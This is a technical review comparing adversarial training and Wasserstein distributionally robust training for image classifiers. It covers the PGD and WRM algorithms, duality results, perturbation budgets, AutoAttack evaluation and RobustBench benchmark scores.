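# Distributionally robust training and adversarial training for image classifiers under test-time perturbation

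## Empirical risk minimisation, adversarial training and distributionally robust training

Adversarial training and distributionally robust training both aim to keep an image classifier accurate when the images it receives in use differ from those it was trained on. Both modify empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, which minimises the average loss on the unmodified training images. Adversarial training grew out of attacks on neural networks. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is older and comes from game theory and robust statistics. Work from 2017 showed that adversarial training is a special case of DRO, and most later comparisons of the two start from that result.

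An image classifier assigns an image to one of $m$ classes. The image is a vector $x$ of pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and its true label is $y$. A neural network with parameters $\theta$ computes a score for each class from $x$, the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, and the classifier returns the most probable class. Training uses a loss, $\ell(\theta;x,y)$, to measure how wrong the network is on a single labelled image. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the true class. It is close to 0 when that probability is close to 1, and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

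A test-time perturbation is a change to an image that the classifier receives after training. In *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification*, Anderson, Gautam and Sojoudi (2022) distinguish perturbations that people cannot perceive from ones they can see but would think nothing of. Their imperceptible example is faint noise that makes a network label a panda as a gibbon, and their visible one is a stop sign with stickers on it, which any driver would still read correctly.

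Ordinary training gives little protection against either kind. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained a network in the ordinary way on MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits. The network classified 99.2% of the clean test digits correctly, but only 6.4% under a simple one-step attack. The attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, a large and plainly visible perturbation.

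### Three objectives in one notation

Let the training set consist of $n$ labelled images $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$, and let $P_n$ be the distribution that puts weight $1/n$ on each of them. ERM solves

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i).$$

The objective in empirical risk minimisation depends only on the loss at the training images. It does not constrain the loss a very short distance from $x_i$, and for an ordinary network the loss is often very high at some nearby point.

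Adversarial training replaces each term with the worst loss within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the image:

$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ \ell(\theta;x',y_i).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation to each image, and its meaning depends on the norm. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, no pixel may change by more than $\varepsilon$. Under the $\ell_2$ norm, the limit applies to the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels may change a lot. Mądry and colleagues treat this min-max problem as the definition of what a robust classifier should achieve. If the inner maximum is small for an image, no permitted perturbation of that image has a high loss, whatever attack produces it.

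In DRO the adversary chooses a whole distribution $Q$ of labelled images:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,W_p(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta;x,y)\big].$$

$W_p$ is the Wasserstein distance of order $p$, a measure of how far $Q$ lies from the training distribution. A common variant drops the hard limit and charges the adversary for movement:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q}\ \Big\{\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta;x,y)]-\gamma\,W_2^2(Q,P_n)\Big\}.$$

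The parameter $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of movement, so a small $\gamma$ means a strong adversary. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, introduced a training method based on this penalised form. Other papers call this method WRM. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, study the same objective and write $\lambda$ instead of $\gamma$.

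### The inner loop of adversarial training

For a network built from ReLU units (the most common kind, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard, as Sinha and colleagues show. Practical adversarial training therefore relies on a search. The standard one is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in spite of its name climbs the loss. With the $\ell_\infty$ norm, one training step goes like this:

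1. Draw a small batch of training images and hold the parameters $\theta$ constant.
2. Start each search at a random point $x^0$ within $\varepsilon$ of the clean image $x$.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and move every pixel by a small amount $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, which gives $x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x^t,y))$.
4. Project back into the budget: reset any pixel that has drifted more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value to the nearest permitted value. The result is $x^{t+1}$.
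5. Repeat the previous two operations a set number of times.
6. Update $\theta$ by an ordinary gradient step on the loss at the perturbed images, with their original labels, then draw a new batch.

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 with $\varepsilon=0.3$. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used 7 steps of size 2 with $\varepsilon=8$, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. The "standard" $\varepsilon$ is therefore 30% of the pixel range on MNIST but only about 3% on CIFAR-10.

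The search in this loop could stop at a local maximum far below the true worst case. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around single images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were similar, with no outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient-based attacks will rarely find much higher losses, though Mądry and colleagues concede that it does not rule out isolated maxima that such attacks miss.

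The parameter update also needs justification, because the worst perturbation changes with $\theta$. For smooth problems, Danskin's theorem shows that the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the gradient of the ordinary loss at the maximising point, so the update can treat the perturbed image as constant. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because ReLU units have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maximisers. The evidence for the update in practice is that the adversarial loss falls steadily during training.

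### Wasserstein distance and duality

To measure how far $Q$ lies from $P_n$, think of the training set as $n$ equal piles of sand and of $Q$ as a different arrangement of the same sand. A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much sand goes from each old position to each new one. The Wasserstein distance of order $p$ is the cost of the cheapest plan,

$$W_p(Q,P_n)=\Big(\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\,\|x'-x\|^p\,\big]\Big)^{1/p},$$

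where $\pi$ ranges over the plans that carry $P_n$ to $Q$, and $x$ and $x'$ are the start and end of each move. At $p=\infty$ the average gives way to the largest distance that any sand moves. Changing a label costs infinitely much under the usual convention, so the adversary moves images and leaves their labels alone.

A larger order $p$ penalises uneven movement more heavily. Suppose there are two training images, and the optimal plan moves one by 2 units and leaves the other in place. The distance is then 1 for order 1, $\sqrt{2}\approx1.41$ for order 2, and 2 for order infinity.

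A search over all distributions looks hopeless for images with thousands of pixels. Duality turns it into $n$ separate searches, one per image. Fix $\gamma$ and take any transport plan. The expected loss at the destinations, minus $\gamma$ times the cost of the plan, is an average over training images of "loss on arrival minus $\gamma$ times squared distance moved". With a price in place of a limit, nothing ties the destination of one image to that of another, so the best plan sends every image to its own best destination:

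$$\max_Q\Big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\gamma W_2^2(Q,P_n)\Big\}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{x'}\Big\{\ell(\theta;x',y_i)-\gamma\|x'-x_i\|^2\Big\}.$$

The version with a hard budget needs one more minimisation, over the price:

$$\max_{W_2(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\varepsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'}\big[\ell(\theta;x',y_i)-\gamma\|x'-x_i\|^2\big]\Big\}.$$

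For every $\gamma$, the right-hand side is at least as large as the left, because any $Q$ within the budget has $W_2^2\le\varepsilon^2$. It is harder to show that some $\gamma$ makes the two sides equal. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, state the result for every finite order, with $p$-th powers in place of squares, provided that the loss does not grow too fast.

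WRM works directly on the per-image problem. For each image in turn it runs gradient ascent from the clean image,

$$x'\leftarrow x'+\eta\big(\nabla_x\ell(\theta;x',y_i)-2\gamma(x'-x_i)\big),$$

with step size $\eta$, and then updates $\theta$ at the point it reaches. There is no projection. The term with $\gamma$ works like a spring that pulls the image back towards its starting point, and the ascent comes to rest where pull and gradient balance, at $x'-x_i=\nabla_x\ell/(2\gamma)$. An image on a steep part of the loss surface therefore travels further than one on a flat part. Sinha and colleagues prove convergence only when $\gamma$ is large enough to make the per-image problem concave.

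The penalty is convenient, but nobody can tell in advance which budget $\varepsilon$, if any, a given $\gamma$ matches. Bai, He and colleagues (2025) avoid a fixed penalty for this reason in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, noting that it may be far from optimal for the intended budget.

### Adversarial training as DRO of order infinity

The link between adversarial training and DRO is a short proposition by Staib and Jegelka (2017), in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. Suppose that $W_\infty(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon$. Then some plan carries the training set to $Q$ without moving anything further than $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss under $Q$ cannot exceed the average of the per-image maxima. The adversary can also reach that average, by sending each image to the worst point in its own $\varepsilon$-ball.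 The two objectives are therefore equal:

$$\max_{W_\infty(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{\|x'-x_i\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y_i).$$

At finite $p$ the adversary is at least as strong. Moving every image by at most $\varepsilon$ keeps the average $p$-th power of the movement at or below $\varepsilon^p$, so everything open to the per-image adversary is open to the distributional one as well. The distributional adversary has further options, because its limit is

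$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|x_i'-x_i\|^p\le\varepsilon^p,$$

a shared budget, which it can spend on the images where movement pays best. (Strictly, the worst distribution may also split one training image between two destinations. Staib and Jegelka bound the effect of this, and the bound shrinks in proportion to $1/n$.)

Both methods therefore belong to one family of objectives, which differ in how the adversary may spread the movement over the images. On MNIST, Staib and Jegelka trained networks with a one-step version of DRO at orders 2, 3, 4 and 7, all with an overall budget of 0.1, and recorded how far the adversary moved each training image. As the order rose, the individual distances clustered around 0.1, and the networks' errors under attack approached those of a network from one-step adversarial training.

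Staib and Jegelka also argue for the stronger adversary because its guarantee can extend to unseen images. Suppose the true distribution of images lies within $\varepsilon_1$ of the training set. Then, by the triangle inequality, DRO with budget $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$ covers every per-image perturbation of size $\varepsilon_2$ applied to the true distribution. Adversarial training alone gives no such guarantee for test images. The argument holds only if the budget spans the gap between the finite training set and the true distribution, and a small $\varepsilon$ may not be large enough.

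### What the objectives have in common at small budgets

When $\varepsilon$ is small, the loss is nearly linear around each image, so the inner maximisations have closed-form solutions. Let $g_i$ be the size of the loss gradient at image $i$, measured in the dual of the norm that limits movement. This is the Euclidean length of the gradient for an $\ell_2$ budget, and the sum of the absolute values of its entries for an $\ell_\infty$ budget. Moving image $i$ a distance $t_i$ in the direction that increases its loss fastest raises the loss by about $g_it_i$. The adversary then chooses the distances to maximise $\frac1n\sum_i g_it_i$.

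With a per-image budget there is nothing to decide. Every $t_i$ equals $\varepsilon$, and the average loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the mean of the $g_i$. With a shared budget of order 2 the constraint is $\frac1n\sum_i t_i^2\le\varepsilon^2$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the best choice makes each $t_i$ proportional to $g_i$, and the loss rises by $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square of the $g_i$. Hölder's inequality gives the general case:

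$$\max_{W_p(Q,P_n)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \approx\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^{\,q}\Big)^{1/q},\qquad \frac1p+\frac1q=1.$$

Order infinity corresponds to $q=1$, the plain mean. Gao and colleagues proved this approximation for smooth losses. In *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2023) applied it to image classifiers, using a version that requires less smoothness.

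If two training images have gradient norms 1 and 7, a per-image budget lets both move by $\varepsilon$, and the average loss rises by $\tfrac12(1+7)\varepsilon=4\varepsilon$. Under a shared budget of order 2, each image moves by $\varepsilon$ times its gradient norm divided by the root mean square norm, which is $\sqrt{(1+49)/2}=5$. The first image therefore moves by $0.2\varepsilon$ and the second by $1.4\varepsilon$. This uses the budget exactly, since the mean squared movement is $\tfrac12(0.04+1.96)\varepsilon^2=\varepsilon^2$. The average loss rises by $\tfrac12(0.2\times1+1.4\times7)\varepsilon=5\varepsilon$.

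The extra $\varepsilon$ comes entirely from shifting perturbation budget to the image with the larger gradient norm. If both gradient norms had been 4, the two adversaries would have chosen the same perturbations and each gained $4\varepsilon$.

For small perturbations, adversarial training and Wasserstein DRO both amount to ERM plus a penalty on how steeply the loss rises around the training images. A comparison at equal $\varepsilon$ will make the shared-budget adversary look somewhat stronger, but in the example a per-image budget of $1.25\varepsilon$ would produce the same total. Changing the budget would not alter the greater weight that DRO of order 2 puts on images where the loss is steeper. Lowering the steep image's gradient norm by a small amount reduces the root mean square seven times as much as the same reduction on the flat image, whereas the two reductions lower the mean equally.

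The same calculation shows what a fixed $\gamma$ buys. To first order the per-image problem is to maximise $g_it-\gamma t^2$, with the answer $t=g_i/(2\gamma)$ and a gain of $g_i^2/(4\gamma)$. Putting this into the dual and minimising over $\gamma$ gives back $\varepsilon$ times the root mean square, at a price of

$$\gamma=\frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) carries out this minimisation for general orders. Solving the formula for the budget shows that a fixed $\gamma$ corresponds to a budget equal to the root-mean-square gradient norm divided by $2\gamma$. Robust training flattens the loss, which shrinks the gradients and therefore the effective budget. A network trained at constant $\gamma$ thus faces a weaker adversary at the end of training than it would if its gradients had stayed the same size.

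None of this applies to large perturbations, because the formula uses only the gradient at the clean image. In the smooth case of Gao and colleagues, the error grows as $\varepsilon^2$ times a constant that measures how quickly the gradient changes from point to point. Suppose this constant is 100 in the two-image example. At $\varepsilon=0.001$, the order-2 term is 0.005 and the error is at most 0.0001, which is negligible. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the term is 0.5 and the error may be as large as 1, so the formula does not give even the rough size of the worst-case loss. The 2026 paper *Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* goes beyond the first-order term, but any expansion around zero is unreliable for perturbations outside the neighbourhood where it holds.

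Mądry and colleagues saw the linear approximation break down in their experiments. Under an $\ell_\infty$ budget, maximising the linear approximation gives the one-step attack called the fast gradient sign method. At small $\varepsilon$, this attack produced images close to those from PGD and was a reasonable adversary to train against. At large $\varepsilon$, networks trained against it learned to resist only the narrow set of images it produces and had no robustness to PGD. The perturbations found by PGD also aligned less with the initial gradient as the budget grew.

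A second difficulty with large budgets is that the search for adversarial images becomes less reliable. With a small $\gamma$, the per-image problem has many local maxima, and gradient ascent from the clean image may settle in a poor one. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that, for an optimal adversary, no exchange of destinations among the training images could shorten the total squared distance. They then construct a two-dimensional example in which running gradient ascent separately from each point violates this condition. Two methods with the same stated objective can therefore train against quite different adversaries, and a difference in their results under large perturbations may come from the search as much as from the objective.

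### Moving images and reweighting them

The name DRO also covers methods that never alter an image. Anderson and colleagues list two main ways of measuring the distance between distributions in machine learning, the Wasserstein distance and the $\phi$-divergences, a family that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A $\phi$-divergence compares how much weight two distributions put on the same points. When the adversary has to stay within a small divergence of the training set, it can make some images count for more and others for less, and that is usually all it can do:

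$$\min_\theta\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),$$

where the weights $w_i$ are non-negative, sum to one and stay close to $1/n$. This is reweighting DRO.

Suppose two training images have losses of 0.2 and 2.0. ERM minimises their average, 1.1. An adversary that can shift the weights to 0.3 and 0.7 raises this figure to 1.46 using the same two images. If the classifier had zero loss on every training image, reweighting could not raise the loss, but a Wasserstein adversary might still find higher losses a short distance from each image.

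A $\phi$-divergence ignores the distance between images. Under the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an invisible change to a single training image already makes the new distribution infinitely far from the old one, because the new one places weight where the training set has none. Gao and colleagues cite earlier results showing that, for small budgets, DRO with a $\phi$-divergence is, to first order, ERM plus a penalty on the variance of the loss across training images. That penalty evens out performance between easy and hard images. It contains no gradient with respect to the pixels, so any protection that reweighting gives against perturbed images is indirect.

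## How the training methods are compared on benchmark images

A comparison of training methods under test-time perturbation depends on the images, the network, the attack, the norm used to measure perturbations, and the perturbation budgets in training and testing. Changing any one of these can shift robust accuracy by several percentage points, often more than changing the training objective does.

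### Datasets and architectures

MNIST images are 28 × 28 greyscale pixels, most of them close to pure black or white. The dataset is so easy that all five methods in the MNIST comparison by Sinha and colleagues reached at least 99% clean accuracy, so only the results under attack could distinguish the methods. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain 32 × 32 colour images in 10 and 100 classes, respectively. ImageNet contains much larger photographs, usually in 1,000 classes.

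Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, attacked one robustly trained ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, on each of the colour datasets. Under AutoAttack, accuracy fell from 84.59% to 55.54% on CIFAR-10, from 65.45% to 27.68% on CIFAR-100, and from 52.92% to 25.26% on ImageNet, although the ImageNet attack could change each pixel by only half as much. The three networks were trained differently, but the gaps between datasets are so large that comparing scores across them is pointless.

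Two further test sets measure accuracy under changes that no adversary chose. CIFAR-10.1 contains new photographs collected to resemble the CIFAR-10 test set, and CIFAR-10-C is the CIFAR-10 test set with common corruptions such as noise and blur. The best accuracy on CIFAR-10-C on RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, is 92.78%, far higher than any model's accuracy under adversarial perturbation.

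Network size and extra training images both affect accuracy under attack. RobustBench lists three CIFAR-10 networks from *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, all trained with the same 100 million synthetic images. The smallest scores 58.50% under attack, the middle one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%. Two networks of identical size from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* score 57.14% without additional images and 65.87% with them. A five-point gain over a published baseline is therefore weak evidence that a new training objective is better, unless both results used the same network and data.

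The convergence guarantee for WRM, a DRO method, requires a smooth network, so Sinha and colleagues replaced ReLUs with exponential linear units (ELUs), which have no kink at zero. They used the same small convolutional network for every method, so the change of unit cannot explain differences between the methods' results.

### What a budget means in pixel values

Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. A budget of 8/255 in the $\ell_\infty$ (maximum) norm lets every value change by up to 8 of these levels. With a Euclidean budget, how much a single value can change depends on how the attack spreads the changes. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3072$ values. An attack with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can change each of them by about $255\times0.5/\sqrt{3072}\approx2.3$ levels, or change a single one by 127 levels.

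| Dataset and budget | Change to one colour value | Greatest Euclidean length |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, maximum norm 8/255 | up to 8 levels | 1.74 |
| ImageNet at 224 × 224 pixels, maximum norm 4/255 | up to 4 levels | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean norm 0.5 | 2.3 levels if spread evenly, 127 if concentrated | 0.5 |
| MNIST, maximum norm 0.3 | up to 76 levels | 8.4 |

Each of the two CIFAR-10 budgets allows some changes that the other rules out. The maximum-norm budget allows changes with a Euclidean length up to three and a half times the Euclidean budget's limit, while the Euclidean budget allows a much larger change to a single pixel.

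Researchers usually treat the first three budgets as small, although a change of 8 levels can be visible on a smooth patch of sky. The MNIST budget is large. Sinha and colleagues give the average Euclidean length of an MNIST image as 9.21, so a perturbation within the usual budget can be nearly as long as the average image. At a maximum-norm budget of 0.5, an adversary can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than giving the same answer for every image.

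### Norms and visibility

A norm measures the size of pixel changes without regard to their pattern. Brightening a whole photograph by 8 levels and adding random speckle of plus or minus 8 levels have the same size in both norms, but the speckle is easier to notice. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice, yet the change can be very large in either norm. Sinha and colleagues point out that large attacks in the maximum norm can make an image unreadable to people, whereas a limit on the sum of the absolute changes allows a concentrated attack on one critical region.

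The Wasserstein framework does not require a norm, because the cost of moving an image can be any measure of difference. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Imperceptible Attacks and Applications to Improve Fairness*, replaced the squared distance in the per-image problem with a measure of image quality, $c$:

$$\max_{x'}\ \big\{\ell(\theta;x',y)-\lambda\,c(x,x')\big\}.$$

Their simpler cost is one minus the structural similarity index (SSIM), a score that compares local structure in two greyscale images and equals 1 when they are identical. An earlier version under the same title, by Hua, Xu and colleagues (2021), gives a one-step solution. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at the original image and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the cost there. The cost has its minimum at the original image, so a small change $\Delta$ costs about $\tfrac12\Delta^\top H\Delta$. The best direction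 is then

$$\Delta\propto H^{-1}g,$$

and the attack takes a step of fixed length along it. With a squared Euclidean cost, $H$ is a multiple of the identity and the attack follows the plain gradient. With SSIM, the attack moves less in directions that damage the structure of the image. On MNIST digits, Hua and colleagues compared the two attacks at equal Euclidean distance. Their examples show the plain gradient step pushing digits towards the shape of the wrong class, while the SSIM step leaves the shape intact. The matrix is too large for this to work on anything but small images.

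For photographs, Hua and colleagues used PieAPP, a neural network that predicts which of two distorted images people would find closer to an original. Their attack runs up to 100 steps of gradient ascent with $\lambda=1$ and stops once the score of a wrong class exceeds that of the true class by a chosen margin. They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet-type images against a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. They then measured the results with two other image-quality networks, LPIPS and DISTS, where lower values mean the changes are less visible.

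With a margin of zero, every attack succeeded, including PGD with a Euclidean norm. The PieAPP perturbations were longer than those from PGD (1.91 against 1.56) but scored slightly better on LPIPS (7.30 against 7.82, in thousandths) and on DISTS. Hua and colleagues describe the two sets of images as similar in visual quality. The comparison with PerC AL, an existing attack based on perceived colour differences, is stronger evidence against using norms to judge visual quality. With a margin of 1, the PieAPP attack made changes twice as long as those of PerC AL (4.45 against 2.22), yet its LPIPS score was a third lower (22.24 against 33.96).

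Hua and colleagues did not have people judge the images because they considered it too expensive, so their evidence is agreement between neural networks that predict human judgement. They also trained classifiers against their attack, but they assessed fairness between photographs from richer and poorer countries, so those results cannot show whether a perceptual cost improves robust accuracy.

### Matching a penalty to a budget

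WRM has a penalty $\gamma$ and no $\varepsilon$, so anyone who wants to compare it with PGD training has to derive a budget. Sinha and colleagues trained WRM first, ran its adversary on the finished network, and measured how far each training image moved. If $T(x_i)$ is the destination of image $i$, the budget for the rival methods is given by

$$\varepsilon^2=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\|T(x_i)-x_i\|_2^2.$$

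On MNIST, distributionally robust training used a $\gamma$ of 0.04 times the average norm of an image, or about 0.37. It was compared with one-step adversarial training, its iterated version, and PGD training, each of which limited the perturbation of every image to a Euclidean norm of at most $\varepsilon$. All the iterative methods took 15 steps.

The comparison limits each competing method's training adversary to the root-mean-square distance by which WRM's adversary perturbed images when attacking the fully trained WRM network. Without a rule like this, one method could look more robust merely because it had trained against an adversary allowed much larger perturbations.

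The two methods can train on very different images even when their averages match. Suppose WRM's adversary moves half the images by 0.5 and the other half by 1.5. The matched budget is then about 1.12, and PGD training moves no image further than that. A test attack with a budget of 1.12 has exactly the budget used in PGD training. An attack with a budget of 1.5 can move images further than any the PGD-trained network saw in training, whereas WRM trained on half its images at that distance.

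The matched budget also depends on the network used to measure it. When Sinha and colleagues ran a penalised attack with one fixed penalty on all their trained networks, the average distance it moved the images differed by orders of magnitude and was smallest for WRM. They took the budget from the WRM network, so they gave the other methods a smaller $\varepsilon$ than the same $\gamma$ would have produced on an ERM network. The measured distance may also be too small if the ascent stops short of the true maximum.

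Another limitation is that the rule fixes the training budget of the methods compared with WRM. Against a test attack with a budget of 2, PGD training at 2 might do much better than PGD training at 1.12, but a matched comparison doesn't include it. Someone who knew the test budget in advance would tune every method for it, including WRM.

Perturbation budgets are harder to match when the norms differ. To compare WRM with methods trained in the maximum norm, Sinha and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to the average, over training images, of the largest change that WRM's adversary made to any pixel. They note that these budgets are relatively large, because a Euclidean adversary tends to concentrate on a few pixels. If it changes four pixels by 0.5 each, the Euclidean length is only 1, but the matched maximum-norm budget is 0.5. A maximum-norm adversary with that budget could change all 784 pixels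 of an MNIST image by 0.5, enough to turn it uniformly grey. This example is extreme, but a milder mismatch would still lower the clean accuracy of the methods trained in the maximum norm and could help them against large attacks.

### AutoAttack and uninformative gradients

PGD can miss a harmful perturbation, so accuracy under PGD is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. For many networks the bound is fairly close. Le and colleagues tested the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 at 8/255 with Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically. Accuracy was 58.39% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss and 55.54% under the full AutoAttack. A two-point lead under PGD alone is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

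The bound can be useless if the network's gradients don't guide the attack, a problem called gradient masking. For example, if a network scores the true class 20 points above every other class, multiplying all its scores by 10 changes no predictions on clean or perturbed images, so the network is exactly as robust as before. But the probability of each wrong class is now about $e^{-200}$, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss then also becomes zero, and a PGD search that starts there does not move, so the network passes the PGD test without being any more robust.

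AutoAttack combines four attacks to make this kind of failure less likely, and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss.
- Auto-PGD with the difference of logits ratio loss. This divides the lead of the true class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so multiplying all scores by a constant has no effect.
- The Fast Adaptive Boundary attack, which looks for the smallest change that crosses into another class.
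- Square Attack, which tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the network's scores, never its gradients.

RobustBench lists four published defences with AutoAttack accuracy below 2% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Another defence, from *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. This makes the network's output jump as the image changes, so the gradient at one image is a poor predictor of the output for nearby images. The defence's accuracy was 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% under Auto-PGD combined with 30 restarts of the gradient-free Square Attack.

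AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a method that adds an operation to a trained network, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. An attack that replaced the added operation with a smooth approximation when computing gradients reduced its score to 73.10%. Perturbations made against the underlying network cut the score of another defence, built on differential equations, from 71.28% to 64.20%. RobustBench flags AutoAttack scores that may be unreliable and ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any accepted attack has achieved. It also restricts the kinds of model it admits, because a fixed set of attacks cannot cover every defence.

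### RobustBench scores as a yardstick

As of April 2026, the CIFAR-10 leaderboard for the maximum norm at 8/255 includes these results:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| PGD training with early stopping | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Best entry with no additional or synthetic images listed | 86.10% | 58.09% |
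| Best entry overall | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The best entry overall comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, which uses a very large network and 300 million synthetic training images. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier reached 70.69% with images from a better generator. It kept adversarial training as the method, which suggests that much of the rise in scores since 2017 reflects data and scale. On CIFAR-100, the best RobustBench score is only 42.66%.

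A DRO paper that uses no additional images should be compared with the rows at 53.42% and 58.09%. Plain PGD training gained about nine points between the second and third rows, with a larger network and training stopped before robust accuracy on unseen images began to fall. A new method that scores 50% on a similar network has therefore not beaten adversarial training, even if its own PGD baseline scored 44%. The baseline should be somewhat lower on a ResNet-18.

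Scores at a Euclidean budget of 0.5 are much higher. In late 2020, RobustBench listed 0.00% for ERM, 69.24% for a standard adversarially trained ResNet-50 and 80.53% for the best entry. The best score has probably risen since, but the ResNet-50 figure is still a baseline for plain adversarial training.

### One budget or a whole curve

A leaderboard score measures a network's accuracy at a single perturbation budget, usually the one its designers trained for. Suppose network A has 55% accuracy at 8/255 and 15% at 16/255, while network B has 50% and 25%. A leaderboard at 8/255 ranks A first, but a plot of error against budget shows the two curves crossing. DRO methods that share a budget across images perturb some training images much further than the average, so testing them at a single per-image budget could easily miss such a difference.

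Sinha and colleagues plotted error over many budgets and marked the training budget with a vertical line. They scaled each budget by the average length of an image, so 0.1 on the Euclidean axis for MNIST means a perturbation of length 0.92, while 0.1 on the maximum-norm axis means a change of 0.1 per pixel.

Curves of accuracy against perturbation budget can also expose a failing attack. A larger budget contains every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so true robust accuracy can never rise with the budget. In the maximum norm, by a budget of 0.5, it can be no higher than the accuracy of a classifier that gives every image the same answer. If a measured curve rises, or levels off well above that accuracy, the attack is failing. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also plots accuracy against attack strength, with results for one optimisation-based attack on CIFAR-10 after 10,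 20, 30 and 40 iterations. If accuracy is still falling at 40 iterations, more would probably lower it further.

Computing full curves with strong attacks takes a long time. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18, Le and colleagues recorded 104 minutes for AutoAttack on a modern graphics processor, and 5 minutes for Auto-PGD with one loss. Sinha and colleagues produced their curves before AutoAttack existed and used only gradient-based attacks, with 15 steps for the iterative ones. They attribute WRM's robustness to smaller gradients near each image, so a gradient-free attack would have been a useful check. They also found that the penalised problem was concave for 98% of the training images at the smaller training budget, which is somewhat reassuring because gradient ascent on a concave function does not get stuck in a poor local maximum.

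## Wasserstein-penalised training on MNIST under small and large attacks

The guarantees for WRM, the Wasserstein-penalised training method, require the problem of finding each image's worst perturbation to be concave. If the penalty $\gamma$ is large enough, the problem is concave, so gradient ascent finds the worst perturbation, training converges, and the worst-case loss has an upper bound that is easy to compute. With a smaller $\gamma$, the adversary is stronger but the guarantees no longer hold, and WRM becomes a heuristic like PGD training, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge. They tested WRM on MNIST with both large and small $\gamma$.

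### The algorithm and the concavity condition

For each training image $x$, WRM runs gradient ascent on $\ell(\theta;x',y)-\gamma\|x'-x\|^2$ from the clean image, then updates $\theta$ at the point it reaches. The convergence theorem assumes that the ascent comes within a tolerance $\delta$ of the maximum. In the MNIST experiments, the ascent takes 15 steps, which does not ensure any particular tolerance. Sinha and colleagues report that training takes 5 to 10 times as long as ERM, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

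Whether the ascent succeeds depends on how sharply the loss curves. Let $L$ be the smoothness constant of the loss, meaning that between any two images the gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance between them. The loss can then curve upwards by at most $L$ in any direction, while the penalty subtracts $2\gamma$ of curvature in every direction. The penalised objective is strongly concave, with a single peak, whenever

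$$\gamma>\frac L2.$$

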